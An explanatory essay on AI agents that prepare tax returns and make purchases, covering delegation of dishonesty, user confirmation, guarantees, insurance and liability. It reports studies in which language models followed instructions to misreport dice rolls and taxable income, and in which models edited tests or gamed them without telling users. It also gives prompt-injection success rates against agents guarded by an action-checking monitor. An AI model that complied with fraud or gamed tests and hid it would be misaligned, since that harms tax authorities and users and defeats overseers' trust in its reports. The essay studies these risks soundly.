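An agent can also file a false return because its user wants one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on this kind of delegation in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program report them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

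Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. In the group that told the program exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% chose honest rules. In the group that picked a set of examples for the program to learn from, about half picked the honest set. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% set it fully to accuracy. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who delegated.

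According to the researchers, this happens because people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a vague instruction lets them profit without saying how. Maya would find it harder to type "invent a donation" than "get me the biggest refund you can". She also has a legal reason to be vague, because the fraud penalty depends on what she knew. An agent that accepts a general goal and hides how it meets that goal therefore lets users cheat with less guilt, and makes the cheating harder to prove.

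The stakes were only a few cents, and a dial is cruder than any real tax product. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they do with today's agents, only about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, which is close to the result with explicit rules. They were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat at dice than a person.

### Whether agents obey dishonest instructions

Human and software agents responded very differently to those instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act on them, paid them for complying, and gave the same instructions to language models, starting with GPT-4. When told to cheat as much as possible at dice, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, although it cost them money.

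The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their earnings, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. This time, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, telling machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and humans 85.0%. The models complied less often than in the first task but still followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

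Researchers tested three reminders as safeguards. One cited general values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess, such as fairness and integrity. Another described inaccurate reporting as dishonest. The strongest prohibited the model from misreporting under any circumstances. The researchers put each reminder either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message.

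The flat prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the dice task, it was the only reminder that made GPT-4o, Claude and Llama mostly honest, while GPT-4 responded to all the reminders. In the tax task, milder reminders worked fairly well when they came at the end of the user's message, except with Llama. Background instructions that only reminded a model of its developer's values were a weak safeguard.

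Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, since a company cannot write a separate prohibition for everything people might ask a general agent to do. This is less difficult for a company selling a tax product, because it knows the task. It could automatically add an instruction to every request that the agent must not enter an amount without a document or the user's specific confirmation. The product guides from OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on payments, passwords and hostile websites. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions does not mention false statements to a tax authority or anyone else, so whether the agent refuses to make one depends largely on how Anthropic has trained the model.

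The team also found that when people could choose an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This could put honest developers at a disadvantage, since tax agents with a reputation for generous refunds might attract customers for the same reason.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on the models of 2026, so the 98% figure may not hold for current agents. The closest recent evidence concerns a different kind of dishonesty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an October experiment in which models received programming tasks they could not complete honestly because the test of success was wrong. Some models edited the test or wrote a solution designed only to pass it.

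Nobody had told these models to cheat, so the experiment is closer to Maya's case than to the dice. Pressure in the instructions raised the odds of cheating by about three-quarters, though the estimate is imprecise. A cue suggesting oversight seemed to reduce cheating, but that could be due to chance. Three models cheated in a total of 264 episodes and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of them.

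The same researchers had asked the models how they would behave in hypothetical dilemmas, but the answers were only weakly related to what the models did in the programming tasks. A developer that wants to know whether its agent would invent a tax deduction therefore has to give it a return with a missing receipt and check the completed form, rather than rely on the agent's own prediction.

### Whether users read what they confirm

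Most of these products rely on the user to catch the model's mistakes. Research on online contracts gives little reason to expect that they will. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 students sign up for an invented social network, and 98% did not notice a clause in its terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child.

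A checkout confirmation is much easier to read than a contract. It can show one flight, one price and the words "non-refundable", and Maya knows what she asked for, so she would probably have noticed $640. A tax return is more like a contract because it has many lines she may not understand. The couple who claimed $2.1 million of mortgage interest are an example of how people can miss errors on one. No published study appears to measure how often users catch an agent's errors on either kind of screen.

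Frequent requests also tire people. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but someone who has approved dozens in a row is likely to look less closely at the next.

Anthropic responded by replacing many of the questions with an automatic check. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, explains that a second program compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. With the check and a scan of incoming web pages, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

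Those figures concern hostile instructions, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect. Still, a program that checks a purchase against the user's request, such as a $640 non-refundable fare against a request for a refundable one at $180, won't miss a mismatch because of fatigue, as a person might. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to watch the agent closely or approve each step when money is involved.

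### What companies promise to pay

Intuit goes further than most developers by promising compensation for errors. It guarantees TurboTax's calculations and makes a similar promise about its human experts' mistakes to customers who pay for their help. Neither promise covers the tax itself, and the calculation guarantee does not cover errors caused by wrong information the customer entered.

Intuit's promise therefore covers mistakes by its engine and its staff, the parts of the service it controls best. The promise probably costs Intuit little, because a tested engine rarely miscalculates. It would be harder to apply if an AI assistant suggested a deduction, the customer accepted it and the engine calculated it correctly. This may soon matter, because Intuit told Money that it was working on an AI agent to determine whether customers had claimed the right deductions and credits.

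Intuit also offers customers their money back if another way of preparing the return produces a larger tax refund. An honest preparer can make that promise, but it makes Intuit pay for deductions it missed, while its accuracy guarantee does not cover every deduction that was too generous. A guarantee covering penalties on any deduction the software chose would fix this imbalance and show customers how far Intuit trusts its own agent.

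Insurers could back such a guarantee. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for claims arising from AI tools that perform worse than expected. If an agent is known to be right 95% of the time, errors in the other 5% would not by themselves trigger a payment, but a fall in accuracy to 85% might. Such a policy gives a developer a reason to measure its agent's accuracy before release and to watch for decline. It would not cover most returns like Maya's, which would result from the agent's usual rate of error.

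Other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would not have paid for Maya's penalty or her ticket anyway. Professional liability insurance is more relevant, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for those policies too. A developer without cover risks more of its own money, which could make it more careful, unless it has so little that going bankrupt would be cheaper.

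### What explains these restraints

Liability for damages does not explain well why developers require users to confirm purchases. Each customer's claim is capped at $100, so few customers would bother to claim and a developer saves little by adding confirmations. The timing also fits poorly, because OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025 for the company's first browser agent, already lists confirmation before a purchase as a requirement. California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy took effect a year later.

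OpenAI explained in that document that it ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Its example was an agent that buys the wrong shoes, leaving the user inconvenienced and frustrated, which is mainly a concern about keeping customers. This explanation doesn't rule out a legal motive, because a company is unlikely to announce that it fears lawsuits, and a lawyer worried about negligence would have recommended the same button.

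Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face much the same American law but restrain their agents differently. Anthropic's browser agent is not allowed to buy anything, OpenAI's asks the user before buying, and Google's checkout buys within a price the user has confirmed. The law alone cannot explain these differences. The companies may differ in their principles, in how reliable they think their agents are, or in how much they hope to earn from shopping. Anthropic stopped requiring approval for every action after its defences against prompt injection improved, which suggests that technical risk is one influence.

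Legal exposure better explains some other limits. Anthropic also prohibits its browser agent from giving investment advice, an activity that governments license. Warnings that a tax return is "for reference only" also look like attempts to limit liability, but they do not restrain the agent or make it check anything.

For tax agents, the rules on electronic filing probably matter more than lawsuits. Perplexity avoids needing IRS authorisation by stopping at a draft. It may also not trust the agent enough to let it file. Intuit has several reasons to keep its engine. The IRS tests tax software before each season, Intuit's guarantee makes it pay for miscalculations, and its reputation depends on accurate returns. Intuit also built the engine long before language models existed. Bill Harris, a former head of TurboTax, told Money that established companies were unlikely to start again.

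The pattern fits the economic prediction that developers will protect customers from losses the customers notice. Agents commonly ask for confirmation before a payment, but the companies' public documents rarely describe a comparable check on whether a tax deduction is true. Tax agents are newer than shopping agents, though, and their developers may still add such checks. Comparing the same agent before and after a change in liability, or in two countries with different rules, would be a stronger test. If an agent asked for receipts only where its developer had to pay for false deductions, the law would be the most likely reason.
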